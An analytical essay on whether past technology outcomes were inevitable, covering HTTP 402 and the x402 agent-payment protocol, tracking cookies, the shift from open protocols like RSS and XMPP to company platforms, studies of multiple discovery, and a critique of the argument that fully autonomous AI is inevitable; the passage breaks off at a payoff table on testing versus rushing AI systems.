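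These arguments make it likely that most general reading on the web would have been free under almost any realistic policy of the 1990s, and that advertising would have paid for much of it. People at the time had imagined a web where readers paid. They wrote code 402 into the protocol and spent years on payment systems, but could not get enough readers and sites to use them. A browser with payments built in might have supported a larger market for specialised work, but publishers would still have had trouble charging for ordinary news.

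The case for inevitability is much weaker for tracking. An advertiser can pay for space next to an article on cars without knowing who reads it, as advertisers always did in magazines. Tracking across the web relied on the cookie, a small piece of text that a site stores in the browser and reads again on the next visit. Lou Montulli developed it at Netscape in 1994 so that sites could remember information such as the contents of a shopping basket. But an advertising company with banners on thousands of sites could also use cookies to recognise the same browser on all of them.

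Engineers noticed this early. In February 1997, the IETF published a cookie standard, which Montulli co-wrote, that told browsers to refuse cookies from outside companies unless the user chose to allow them. Netscape and Microsoft accepted them by default anyway. Because these two companies made nearly all the browsers people used, a different decision by both was a realistic possibility, and it would have made profiling considerably harder, though advertisers would still have had reasons to look for other methods.

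### Code 402 after thirty years

Engineers kept trying to revive code 402. A 2017 proposal to standardise its use expired without being adopted (IETF, 2017). In May 2025, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, a protocol that lets AI agents pay for what they request online. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, the agent sends back a signed authorisation, and the server confirms the payment (Agentic AI Foundation, *402 Payment Required*). Raggett described almost the same exchange in 1994. Agents usually pay in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to keep the value of a dollar, and each transfer costs less than a cent.

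Visa, Mastercard and American Express are among the 40 members of an organisation that the Linux Foundation (2026) launched in July 2026 to run the protocol. The IETF's *Payment Auth Scheme* (2026), a draft standard from September, would require servers to use code 402 whenever they request payment.

Visa counted 109.6 million x402 payments worth $15.0 million by 21 April 2026, after excluding tests and sham trades. That is about 14 cents each, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. By September the total had passed 165 million payments and $50 million, according to data from the research firm Chainalysis in FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), though the two counts may use different methods. Speculators made many of the early payments, some to get a joke cryptocurrency called PING, as BIIA's *x402 Foundation Launches Under Linux Foundation With 40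 Members* reports. The sums are still tiny compared with advertising revenue, since Google takes in more than $50 million from ads in two hours.

Agents mostly use x402 to pay for access to AI models, followed by data and search results. Cloudflare's pay-per-crawl service is closer to the original idea because it uses code 402 to let websites charge bots for reading their pages. *HTTP 402 Payment Required*, on sysdesign-wiki, dates the service to July 2025.

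Stratechery expected agents to suit small payments because software does not tire of making tiny decisions. The growth of x402 is consistent with that, but it does not show why micropayments failed in the 1990s, because payments have also become cheaper since then. A better test would let human readers pay a cent for an article just as cheaply and easily, but no browser supports the 402 status code, according to MDN's *402 Payment Required*.

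## How Web 2.0 moved from open protocols to company platforms

In the early 2000s, people publishing on the web usually needed their own site or blog. Programmers were building open protocols that let anyone's software exchange headlines, messages and logins. Twenty years later, most online conversation took place on platforms, where one company hosts the users and their data and sets the rules of exchange.

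### What Tim O'Reilly expected

After the dot-com crash, staff at the computer-book publisher O'Reilly noticed that the surviving internet companies had some things in common. One employee, Dale Dougherty, came up with the name "Web 2.0", and the first conference under that name took place in October 2004. The firm's founder, Tim O'Reilly, tried to define the term in *What Is Web 2.0* (2005), contrasting Britannica Online with Wikipedia, and personal websites with blogs. Web 2.0 companies ran services over the internet instead of selling software, and their services improved as more people used them.

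O'Reilly expected these companies to gain power by owning data. Microsoft had dominated personal computers by controlling the interfaces that other programs relied on, but nobody owned the web's protocols. MapQuest had pioneered web maps in 1995 using licensed data, and Yahoo, Microsoft and Google caught up by licensing the same data. Amazon also began with a catalogue of books it had bought from elsewhere, but its customers added reviews, and after ten years Amazon had become the main source of information about books. O'Reilly saw a race to own data on locations, identities, public events and products. He expected companies to tighten their control over data, and a "Free Data" movement to oppose them within a decade.

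O'Reilly's later *Toward a Global Brain* explains this with a rule from the business scholar Clayton Christensen: when one stage of an industry becomes cheap and interchangeable, profits tend to reappear at a neighbouring stage. Free browsers and servers made software a poor source of profit, so profits moved to services built on data that rivals could not copy.

The 2005 essay shows that O'Reilly did hold the views he later recalled. He was right about the main point but wrong about some details. He thought that social networks in which both people must confirm a connection, such as Friendster and LinkedIn, could not grow as the web had, but Facebook worked that way and had a billion users by 2012. He also expected that controlling protocols would create little lock-in, but Google and Facebook later closed off protocols they had once supported.

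### RSS and Google Reader

RSS is a format in which a website lists its latest items, so a program called a feed reader can collect news from many sites in one place. In 1999 the analyst Kevin Werbach predicted that this kind of syndication would become the core model of the internet economy and let people "retain control over their online personae". Two-Bit History (2018) traces what happened instead.

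Two groups invented RSS, one at Netscape and the other at the blogger Dave Winer's company, and they disagreed about what it was for. Winer wanted to keep the format simple, while others wanted extensions so that it could carry more than headlines. By 2003 there were three competing versions. The quarrel used up effort that could have improved RSS, but people still adopted it. The *New York Times* was offering RSS headlines by 2004, and millions of people came to use Google Reader, a feed reader launched in 2005.

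Some people were already favoring Twitter over RSS years before Google closed Reader in July 2013, although people often blame the closure for the decline of RSS. In May 2009 the technology writer Steve Gillmor was telling readers to leave RSS for Twitter, which could show what people thought of an article as well as the article itself. In persistent.info's *10th Anniversary of Google Reader Shutdown* (2023), an engineer who worked on Reader remembers hearing the same from influential users in 2007. The engineer did not understand why anyone would prefer a product that limited posts to 140 characters and did not keep track of what they had read, but most people evidently cared more about convenience and the company of others.

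Google's decisions did contribute to the decline of Reader itself. The company said that fewer people were using it. Shih (2013), Reader's former product manager, says in *Ex-Google Reader PM on Why is Google killing Google Reader* that managers tried to move the team to other social projects in 2008, 2009 and 2010. In 2011 Google moved Reader's sharing features to its new social network, Google+, and Shih thinks usage fell as a result. Shih had left before Google closed Reader and calls this speculation, but the engineer's account supports it. In 2011 a marketing colleague asked to approve all of Reader's tweets, because an executive did not want users to think that Google was still working on it. BuzzFeed's *Google Reader Died Because No One Would Run It* adds that the project had no engineering lead and Google's leaders were not looking for one.

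Google Reader had also weakened its competitors. *Google Reader Killed RSS*, written by the builder of a rival feed reader, argues that Google did enough harm by letting Reader stagnate after it had taken over the market.

People who left Google Reader could take their subscriptions with them. *Google Reader was building the wrong future* (Guay, 2026) reports that three million joined a competitor, Feedly, within two weeks of the shutdown announcement. Guay writes for a company that sells email newsletters and benefits from the idea that open formats last, but the blogs and their feeds did survive. The network of people who had shared articles with one another disappeared, because it existed only on Google's servers.

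### XMPP and the chat services

XMPP, also called Jabber, is an open protocol for instant messaging. As with email, each user has an account on a server, and the servers pass messages to one another, an arrangement engineers call federation. Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in August 2005 and connected it to other XMPP servers in early 2006.

In February 2010 Facebook let its users chat through outside XMPP programs. Facebook's users were sending more than two billion chat messages a day (Piantino, 2010, *Integrating Facebook Chat Everywhere*), but they still could not reach people on other servers. In *Welcome, Facebook!*, stpeter (2010), a member of the XMPP community, imagined that connecting to other servers was "only a matter of time", since Google had also taken some months to do it. Facebook never did, and it ended support for outside programs in 2015.

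In May 2013 Google began replacing Talk with Hangouts, which dropped federation. Google users could keep using outside programs for the time being, but their contacts on other servers stopped appearing as available. Google did not notify them of this, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

Spam does not explain the decision well. Earlier that spring, Google had blocked invitations from outside servers as a crude way to stop spam. In April it replaced the block with proper filters, according to the Free Software Foundation's *Google reinstates federated instant messaging* (Reinish, 2013). It still abandoned federation a month later.

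Ploum, who helped develop XMPP, gives a better explanation in *How to Kill a Decentralised Network (such as the Fediverse)* (2023): by 2013, most conversations on the XMPP network were between Google users. Suppose one company hosts 90% of a network's users, and people choose their contacts without regard to who hosts them. If the company cuts the connection, its own users lose a tenth of their contacts, and everyone else loses nine tenths. Few of the company's users will complain, and many outsiders will have to open accounts with it. Ploum opened a Google account for this reason, to keep in touch with friends.

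Ploum believes that XMPP would have grown more slowly without Google and would now be the default decentralised way to communicate. Gruber (2023), a technology blogger, sees no way XMPP could have remained relevant. Early instant messaging reached people only while they were logged in with the program open, whereas modern services store messages until the recipient sees them. A Google manager gave a similar reason for the change in Disruptive Telephony's *Did Google REALLY Kill Off All XMPP/Jabber Support In Google+ Hangouts?* (2013), explaining that Talk was meant for business users, while Hangouts was supposed to be social and always available.

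Mobile phones made the old kind of chat program obsolete, but XMPP was still useful. WhatsApp built its service on a version of XMPP and closed it to outsiders. Moxie Marlinspike, founder of the encrypted messaging service Signal, cites WhatsApp in Signal's *Reflections* to argue that federated services are "stuck in time". WhatsApp could give more than a billion people end-to-end encryption, which hides messages even from the company, with one software update. Nobody can do that for email, because thousands of providers would have to agree. *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’* replies that, by this reasoning, people should also give up on the web, since its protocol, HTTP, is on Marlinspike's list of things stuck in time.

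Marlinspike is right that a single company can change a service faster, and speed mattered a lot when people were moving to phones. WhatsApp also identified people by their phone numbers, so new users could immediately see which friends had joined. XMPP would probably have lost most casual users to such services even if Google had stayed. Google's departure still did great damage because it cut XMPP's remaining users off from most of the people they wanted to reach.

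### OpenID and Diaspora

OpenID, which the programmer Brad Fitzpatrick created in 2005, let people log in to many sites with one account. Each site sent visitors to a provider of their choice, which confirmed who they were. Large companies were happy to act as providers but less willing to accept accounts confirmed by their rivals. Users also had to understand why their username was a web address. In 2008 Facebook offered sites a single button that did the same job and could also give them a visitor's name and list of friends.

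Many "Sign in with Google" buttons now use a later standard, OpenID Connect. Anyone may run a provider using it, but most sites show buttons for only a few large companies. The open protocol succeeded, but users still came to depend on a few providers. In 2005, O'Reilly had named identity as one of the prizes companies were competing for. He saw PayPal and Amazon as contenders and did not mention Facebook.

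Diaspora, a federated social network that students launched in 2011, was a more direct challenge to Facebook. *It Isn't About The Technology* (Rosenthal, 2018) reports that the first version had basic security errors, investors pressed the founders to find a more profitable business, and the core team broke up. After six years, Diaspora had just under 60,000 active users, while 1.37 billion people used Facebook every day. Better funding might have fixed the software, but Diaspora would still have had to persuade people to leave the network where their friends were.

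### What experts expected of 2020

Werbach and stpeter both wanted the protocols they wrote about to succeed. In four surveys between 2005 and 2011, Elon University and the Pew Research Center asked a wider range of technology experts about life in 2020. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) returns to eight of the predictions. The experts chose whether to take part, so the percentages describe only those who answered.

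Two of the eight concern control. In 2005–06, 56% agreed that by 2020 a worldwide network would let different systems work together and give anyone mobile access at very low cost. Phones and networks from different companies came to work together, but the main chat services on them did not. In 2011, 51% expected technology firms to protect their users from government interference. Stowe Boyd, who had doubted this at the time, said in 2020 that companies in many countries were openly helping repressive governments watch their citizens.

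None of the eight predictions concerned whether a few companies would come to dominate online life. O'Reilly had seen this possibility, though, and had described the race to own data before most of these surveys took place. The experts were mostly answering questions about the internet's effects on people. In 2009–10, for example, 81% thought it would make people more intelligent.

Jamais Cascio, one of the experts who took that side, told Elon University in 2020 that he himself had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion. He said blogs and RSS had made the internet look like a medium for information in the 2000s, when it was really a medium for interaction. That neatly explains why RSS lost to social networks. Neat explanations of a known result deserve some suspicion, but this one holds up fairly well because Gillmor had already given much the same reason in 2009 for preferring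 Twitter.

### Economics or choices

Rosenthal argues that a few companies came to dominate the web for economic reasons, so better decentralised technology will not displace them. If Diaspora had been much better than Facebook in ways ordinary users cared about, Facebook could have bought the team or copied the features. It had almost $40 billion in cash and short-term investments and more than a thousand engineers. Copying the features would have been easier than inventing them because Facebook already had a working system to add them to.

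In the internet engineers' discussion of why the web centralised, Andrew Sullivan places the causes earlier. Usenet readers usually got messages from a nearby server without caring where they came from, but a web address begins with the name of a site, which made the site's identity valuable. Advertising paid for many sites, so their owners also had a reason to keep visitors from leaving. Sullivan thinks these conditions "all but guaranteed" something close to monopoly, although he is not sure he fully believes his own argument. He thinks that if browsers had looked up documents by codes identifying their content, wherever copies were stored, the web would have had no concept of a site.

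Ben Werdmuller blames choices of business model and design instead, but he concedes that most people did not want to learn HTML, the language of web pages, or pay for hosting, and so needed easy publishing platforms. The economic explanation also leaves room for choice. Carpenter thinks unregulated markets always end in monopolies or cartels "unless there is effective anti-trust regulation", and Sullivan mentions the prevailing American view of antitrust as one of the causes. Rosenthal cites the legal scholar Lina Khan, who criticised American courts and regulators for judging competition mainly by its short-term effect on prices, a standard that makes it hard to object to a service that is free to its users.

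The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether governments could realistically have acted differently. The European Union's Digital Markets Act shows that they could have. Since March 2024, it has required Meta, Facebook's parent company, to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask. American regulators could also have stopped Facebook from buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. They later tried to undo both purchases, but a federal judge ruled against them in November 2025.

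### The open networks that remain

Email is the clearest counterexample to the idea that economic pressure always closes open networks. A few companies host a large share of the world's mailboxes, and although they have had decades to cut off outsiders, they still exchange mail with them. Email was already universal when these companies arrived, and none of them hosts nearly everyone. If a company with 30% of all users stopped exchanging mail with other providers, its customers would lose about 70% of their contacts. The same network effects that helped Google to leave XMPP therefore give it a reason to keep Gmail open to other providers.

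Email is still open, but spam has given large providers a lot of power over the rest. Since 2024, Google and Yahoo have required anyone who sends bulk mail to their users to prove where it comes from and keep spam complaints low. Anyone can run a mail server without permission, but its messages may end up in the spam folder.

Podcasting has stayed largely open. In December 2000 Winer's version of RSS gained a tag for attaching files, which podcasters soon used to distribute audio. Any app can still play a show from its public feed. Spotify paid large sums for exclusive shows, including Joe Rogan's, but in 2024 it let Rogan's show return to other services. Unlike social network users, podcast listeners gain little from using the same app as their friends. But podcasts could still move to company platforms. YouTube said in early 2025 that a billion people a month were using it for podcasts,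 and it hosts the videos itself.

Social networks are a harder test for open protocols, because people join them to reach each other. ActivityPub, which became a web standard in 2018, connects servers that run programs such as Mastodon, a service similar to Twitter. When someone posts, their server sends a copy to their followers' servers. The AT Protocol, which the company Bluesky developed, keeps each user's posts in a store that the user can move to another host without losing their followers. Different apps can display posts from all the stores.

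After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Mastodon briefly reached about 2.5 million monthly users, then fell back to around a million. Bluesky had about 40 million registered accounts by late 2025, although far fewer people used it on a given day. Nearly all Bluesky users kept their data on the company's servers. Meta's Threads, which lets users share posts with Mastodon, had more than 400 million monthly users.

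These figures mostly support Rosenthal. Better protocols did not draw people away from the big platforms until a new owner changed one of those platforms, and the largest newcomer, Threads, could recruit users from Instagram. But Bluesky attracted far more users than Diaspora ever did, so lock-in was weaker than it looked in 2018. Ploum had warned that only Meta would gain if it joined the ActivityPub network. Threads did grow much faster than Mastodon, but it probably would have done so without joining.

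### Which parts were hard to avoid

Most people were always going to publish through services that somebody else ran, because running a server takes skill and time, and fighting spam takes more. Social networks were also likely to take most of the audience from feed readers, because the networks let people talk about what they read. Under almost any realistic policy, a few of these networks would have become very large.

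Closing the platforms to outsiders was much easier to avoid. Google federated its chat service for seven years and had just solved its latest spam problem when it stopped federating. If it had continued, XMPP would probably have remained a modest but useful link between services. Facebook had less reason to federate, because by 2010 most of the people its users wanted to reach were already on it. Realistically, only a law could have made it do so.

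Stronger merger control would have changed who owned the platforms more than how they worked. If Facebook hadn't bought Instagram and WhatsApp, it would have had to compete with them, and its users might have had better terms. But each of the three companies would still have had a reason to keep its users' connections and data to itself.

A duty to connect would have dealt with that more directly and would have been easier to introduce early. In 2006, Google Talk was just beginning to federate, and Facebook was still mainly a service for students. By 2024, WhatsApp had around two billion users, and engineers had to work out how to connect it to other services without weakening its encryption.

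## Simultaneous invention and the argument that AI's course is already fixed

Some outcomes look inevitable in hindsight because they nearly were. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone. On the same day, Elisha Gray's lawyer notified the patent office of an almost identical design. If Bell had given up that January, Americans would probably have had telephones at about the same time.

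Sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" for cases in which two or more people independently find or invent the same thing at about the same time. Such cases are the best evidence that some technologies would have appeared no matter who was working on them. The founders of Mechanize rely on them to argue that nobody can now change the course of AI.

### The case from multiples

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 multiple discoveries, gathered mainly from histories of science. It includes calculus, natural selection, the telegraph and sunspots, which four people observed in 1611. At least six men claimed to have independently thought of the electric railway. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010). Kelly thinks that if multiple discoveries are common,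 a replay of history should produce much the same inventions in much the same order.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 examples by 1961, according to a passage by Brian Potter in (Roughly) Daily (2025). Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas and suggested that all scientific discoveries, including those that only one person is known to have made, are "in principle multiples", a phrase quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Once a discovery is public, other scientists stop looking for it, so we never learn who would have made it next. Henry Cavendish is a useful exception because he left many of his results unpublished and other scientists later arrived at the same results.

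Merton's reasoning is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute. When several people independently make the same discovery, that counts in its favour, but a discovery made only once does not count against it.

Merton also attached conditions that people who cite him often leave out. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He admitted that nobody knew how many researchers were enough. Historians know who solved a problem, but usually not how many others tried and failed. Merton warned that if funders supported only one team to avoid duplication, the discovery might become "anything but inevitable", at least for a while.

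### What the lists cannot show

The number of multiples depends on how loosely we define "the same" discovery. Ogburn and Thomas credit three parties with a process for producing aluminium: Charles Martin Hall, Paul Héroult and the Cowles brothers. Hall and Héroult found the same method, which was to dissolve aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and pass an electric current through it. The Cowles brothers heated the oxide with carbon in an electric furnace and got aluminium alloys. Their process counts as the same invention only if we define the invention as "a way to get aluminium using electricity", and almost any invention becomes a multiple if we define it broadly enough.

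Some of the discoverers were not independent either. The list credits the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years later and knew Archimedes' work. Even people who have never heard of one another may be relying on the same recent invention. The four observers of sunspots all had telescopes, which had spread across Europe in the previous three years. Their agreement shows that sunspots were hard to miss in 1611, but it isn't evidence that the telescope was inevitable.

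People with the same education can also make the same mistakes. The list includes Erasmus Darwin and Jean-Baptiste Lamarck for the theory that organisms inherit traits their parents acquired during life, which biologists later rejected. Two people may therefore arrive at the same idea because they have read the same things, rather than because no other idea was possible.

The most serious gap is that no list can include discoveries people could have made but never did. The closest evidence comes from discoveries that people ignored and then made again much later. Gregor Mendel presented his laws of heredity to a local scientific society in 1865, and three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. Ogburn and Thomas count this as a multiple, and it does suggest that somebody was bound to find the laws eventually, but biology still went without them for 35 years.

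### How common multiples are

To measure how often multiples happen, researchers must also count discoveries that only one person made. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts. In 1966 Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences, and 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But only 1.2% said it had already happened to their current project. Since people are on average halfway through a project when surveyed, Clancy estimates the risk of being beaten at about 2.5% per project.

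The two figures are compatible. A scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk of being scooped, has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once. Multiples can therefore be a normal part of a scientist's career, as Merton said, even though they make up a small share of all discoveries.

Hill and Stein got a similar result from better data. Biologists who work out a protein's structure usually deposit it in a shared database before they publish, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had been working on the same protein. This was true of 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

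The rate of simultaneous invention is much lower in patent records. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, so officials had to investigate when two applicants claimed the same invention. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds found 1,329 decisions in such disputes between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy calculates is about 0.02% of successful applications. The true rate must be higher, because an inventor who hears that a rival has already applied may never file. INSEAD Knowledge also points out that scientists can share credit for a discovery. The patent system is less flexible, so the loser of a race to invent something is less likely to appear in the record.

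Whether a discovery was inevitable depends on whether someone else would have made it later if its discoverer had given up. Clancy estimates how likely this is by assuming that the chance of someone else making the discovery stays the same every year. The table extends his calculation.

| Chance each year that someone else makes the discovery | Chance that someone makes it within 20 years | Years until the chance reaches 50% |
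|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 693 |
| 2% | 33% | 34 |
| 3% | 46% | 23 |
| 10% | 88% | 7 |

In this model, every discovery is certain to happen if we wait long enough. Saying that a discovery would have come "eventually" therefore adds almost no information unless we also say how long it would have taken. At the rates measured by Hagstrom and by Hill and Stein, an average discovery could easily take another generation.

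But more people look for important discoveries. Hill and Stein found that teams crowded around the proteins that seemed likely to attract the most citations. The most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy suggests that the yearly chance for an important discovery might be about 10%, which would make a long delay unlikely. This figure is only illustrative, but it shows how multiples can be rare overall and still common among famous discoveries.

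Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Neural networks, which few people thought worth studying in the 1970s, are a good example.

Wars have also provided rough experiments by cutting scientists off from one another. After the First World War began, scientists' citations of work from the other side fell by 85%, and Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger found that the titles of papers from the two sides became less alike each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that Americans had hardly explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned, in about 1990, that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. But the arrival of Soviet ideas did not clearly transform American mathematics. Clancy suggests that the most important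 results may already have reached the United States, or that Americans may have found them independently.

### The trunk and the branches

Clancy concludes that the "main trunk" of science and technology is robust but the branches and twigs could have grown elsewhere. He gives further reasons in his essay on whether technologies are inevitable, where he expects the major paradigms, but not the details, to appear in any case.

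Clancy argues that the details of technology are open, first because so many inventions are possible. Many inventions combine existing parts, and a hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three, and about 10³⁰ groups of any size. Inventors can have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and Clancy thinks their search has been rather haphazard.

His case for convergence is that most combinations are probably useless. If only a few work well, inventors who start in different places may end up with the same ones. People can also search more cleverly than evolution. Once physicists understood the conservation of energy, for example, engineers could dismiss every design for a perpetual motion machine without building any. And people can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes.

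Both halves of this claim are reasonable, but they depend heavily on what counts as "major". Electric power is a major paradigm, and the voltage of a wall socket is a detail. It is less obvious whether a personal computer, or an AI model that anyone can download, is a major paradigm or a detail.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues make a much stronger claim than Clancy. They argue that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

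1. Inventions follow soon after their prerequisites.
2. Isolated societies converge on the same basic technologies.
3. Humanity cannot forgo a technology that offers quick, overwhelming advantages and has no good substitute.
4. Fully autonomous AI would be such a technology.
5. Therefore somebody will build it, whatever anyone chooses now.

The first two premises are supposed to show that technologies form a fixed "tech tree" that people discover rather than design. The conclusion depends more on the third and fourth. Developers are already working on autonomous AI and have many of its prerequisites, so it matters less whether ancient societies would have reached the same point.

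### Premise 1: inventions follow soon after their prerequisites

Barnett and colleagues support this premise with the telephone, the aluminium process and the jet engine, for which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle each first ran their own design in the spring of 1937. They also quote Merton's claim that multiple independent discoveries are the dominant pattern in science, but leave out his conditions.

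Their most recent example is GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. They estimate from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power needed to train it became available only around 2020.

The invention came quickly in all four cases, but Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, gives others in which it did not. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared device for calculating astronomical events, and nobody made machines of similar complexity again until at least the fourteenth century. Barnett and colleagues could answer that some other prerequisite, such as wealthy customers, must have been missing. This may be true, but if every delay proves that a prerequisite was missing, the premise becomes true by definition. Ogburn had noticed the same difficulty in explaining why nobody invented the aeroplane ten years earlier.

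Prerequisites also leave the order of most inventions open. Drago points out that people do not need bigger arrows before they can make bigger shields. If four inventions form two pairs, and in each pair the first must come before the second, the four can still appear in six different orders. With ten such pairs, there are more than two quadrillion possible orders. Something else, such as demand or funding, must determine which one occurs.

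Drago believes that a few choices brought general AI decades closer. Google published the design of the transformer, on which today's language models are based. Donors who expected no profit pledged a billion dollars to OpenAI. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, although most of its staff did not expect it to succeed.

"Decades" is a guess, and the best argument against it is that falling costs limit how long such a delay can last. If the price of a given amount of computing halves every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2022 would cost about $3 million in 2032. Many more organisations could then afford to try it, even if OpenAI had never existed. An indefinite delay is therefore unlikely if chips would have improved as quickly without AI companies' spending, but a delay of five or ten years remains entirely possible.

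### Premise 2: isolated societies converge

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had been developing separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigation, cities with street grids, the number zero, currency, bureaucracies and professional armies. They say that separate civilisations also independently invented metallurgy, writing and the wheel.

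The wheel is an awkward example because Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figures, which may have been toys, but nobody there used them for transport. One explanation is that the region had no suitable animals to pull carts. Drago objects that people could have used wheelbarrows and handcarts. He adds that the Incas had llamas, which can pull a cart, but used them as pack animals instead.

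This objection works only against the stronger version of the premise. The toys suggest that people invented the wheel at least twice, which supports Barnett and colleagues if "inevitable" means only that a technology will be invented. It doesn't support them if the word also means that the technology will prevail, as it does in Kelly's stronger sense. Barnett and colleagues say that societies converge when they face similar problems and constraints, and the Incas' steep mountain paths may have made carts a poor choice. But then we have to know a society's circumstances before we can say which technologies it will adopt.

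Many of the shared technologies also appeared thousands of years earlier in Eurasia than in the Americas. Societies can therefore converge over thousands of years and still differ enormously in any given century.

The essay leaves out the best evidence for the premise. The Technium argues that early technologies appeared in a similar order on different continents when news could hardly travel between them. A shared order is harder to dismiss than a list of similarities, because anyone who compares two large societies can find some things they have in common. But this evidence is about basic technologies over millennia, and whether AI companies will replace workers or assist them is a much finer distinction.

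Today's societies are not isolated, so if one country develops autonomous AI, others can copy or buy it. Drago rightly distinguishes spreading an invention from inventing it, but the Mechanize argument's conclusion requires only one successful inventor.

### Premise 3: nobody can forgo a decisive technology

Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have restricted some technologies. They set aside nuclear power because it has substitutes, and human cloning because its advantages would take decades to appear, and they treat nuclear weapons as the real test.

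Drago complains that this makes the theory unfalsifiable, because its defenders can call a technology's advantages decisive if people develop it and not decisive if they don't. The complaint is fair if we judge the advantages only by what happened. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying beforehand how large an advantage has to be and how quickly it must arrive. They partly do this for AI by predicting rapid economic growth for countries that adopt it. But they give no date for full automation, so waiting could never prove them wrong about it.

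A better objection is that people can create substitutes. Fossil fuels once had no competitive alternative for most uses. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they were still expensive, manufacturers learned to make the equipment more cheaply, and renewable electricity now competes with coal and gas on price. Drago calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up some technologies relative to others. So whether a dangerous technology has a good substitute may depend on what people funded twenty years earlier.

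Other critics point to moments when one person's decision could have changed history. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems indicated that five American missiles were incoming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. A report might not have led to war, because his superiors would still have had to decide what to do. But a nuclear war in 1983 would have changed the history of computing, so the claim that technology will develop in roughly the same way "regardless of what choices we make" is too strong.

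Barnett and colleagues could reply that a catastrophe of this kind would stop nearly all technological progress at once, so it does not show that people can choose one technology over another. They could also deny that small differences always add up, since a marble in a bowl reaches the bottom after many different pushes. But Petrov's case shows that one person can disrupt the conditions that make different paths lead to the same outcome.

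The premise also assumes that humanity will remain as bad at coordination as it has been. Some critics reply that cooperation could improve, perhaps with the help of AI systems that make forecasts or help people reach agreements. The record of failed restrictions reflects what societies could manage with the institutions they had. This is a gap in the argument, but better cooperation is so far only a possibility. It would have to come before autonomous AI does and include every country able to build such AI.

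### Premise 4: full automation beats assistance

Barnett and colleagues compare giving a human cleaner a better vacuum with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tools are, the cleaner has to be in the room, whereas a manufacturer can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms without any cleaners. Barnett and colleagues expect the same to be true of virtually every job.

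Drago thinks that AI that assists people could stay competitive for a long time. It has more potential customers, since there are more workers than employers, and companies that sell to individuals can usually improve their products faster. He has an interest in this being true because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve one person. Mechanize has an equally obvious interest in full automation. Part of Drago's case rests on the weakness of AI agents in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

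Whether to keep a person involved often depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake in one task out of 100, each mistake costs $1,000, and a person can catch every mistake by spending $5 of time on each task. Without the person, mistakes would cost an average of $10 per task, so keeping the person saves money. If the system improves to one mistake in 1,000 tasks, the average cost falls to $1, and removing the person saves money.

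This supports Barnett and colleagues in the long run, at least for jobs in which customers do not care whether a human does the work. But the calculation also depends on who pays for the mistakes. If the company can leave the whole cost to its customers or the public, removing the person saves it $5 at either error rate. Law and insurance can therefore affect when companies automate a job and how reliable their systems are when they do.

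### What the argument leaves out

If all four premises are true, they imply, in terms of the five questions about the picture phone, that somebody will build autonomous AI and that many people will use it. They also give a rough idea of when, although Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate it. Barnett and colleagues also say that technologies will develop "in roughly the same way", but none of their premises supports this for the form that AI takes, who controls it or how safely companies introduce it.

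Their own example of the telephone shows the difference. Bell's application was the fifth that the patent office recorded that day, Gray's notice was the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, bought the rights to Gray's designs and entered the telephone business, but Bell's company sued, and Western Union withdrew in 1879. If Gray had received the patent, one company might have controlled both the telegraph and the telephone. In Britain, the Post Office took over nearly all telephone service in 1912. The invention was close to inevitable by 1876, but it did not have to lead to private monopoly in the United States or public ownership in Britain.

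Timing also matters for safety. A five-year delay hardly matters to whether a technology will ever exist, but if autonomous AI would otherwise arrive in five years, that delay doubles the time researchers have to learn how to control it. Barnett and colleagues think delay would be a mistake because automation could bring medical cures and great wealth sooner. Their argument weighs the benefits and harms of delay, so it makes sense only if people can affect the timing.

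### Whether competition settles the rest

Barnett and colleagues could reply that competition also determines who controls AI and how carefully they introduce it. A company that spends an extra year on testing may lose its customers to one that doesn't. If large companies can train better models, small companies will disappear. On this view, the people in charge have little more choice about safety or control than about the technology itself.

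The pressure is real, but its effect depends on the rules. Suppose two companies must each decide whether to test a new system fully or rush it out. The table gives one company's profit, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival tests | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 2 |

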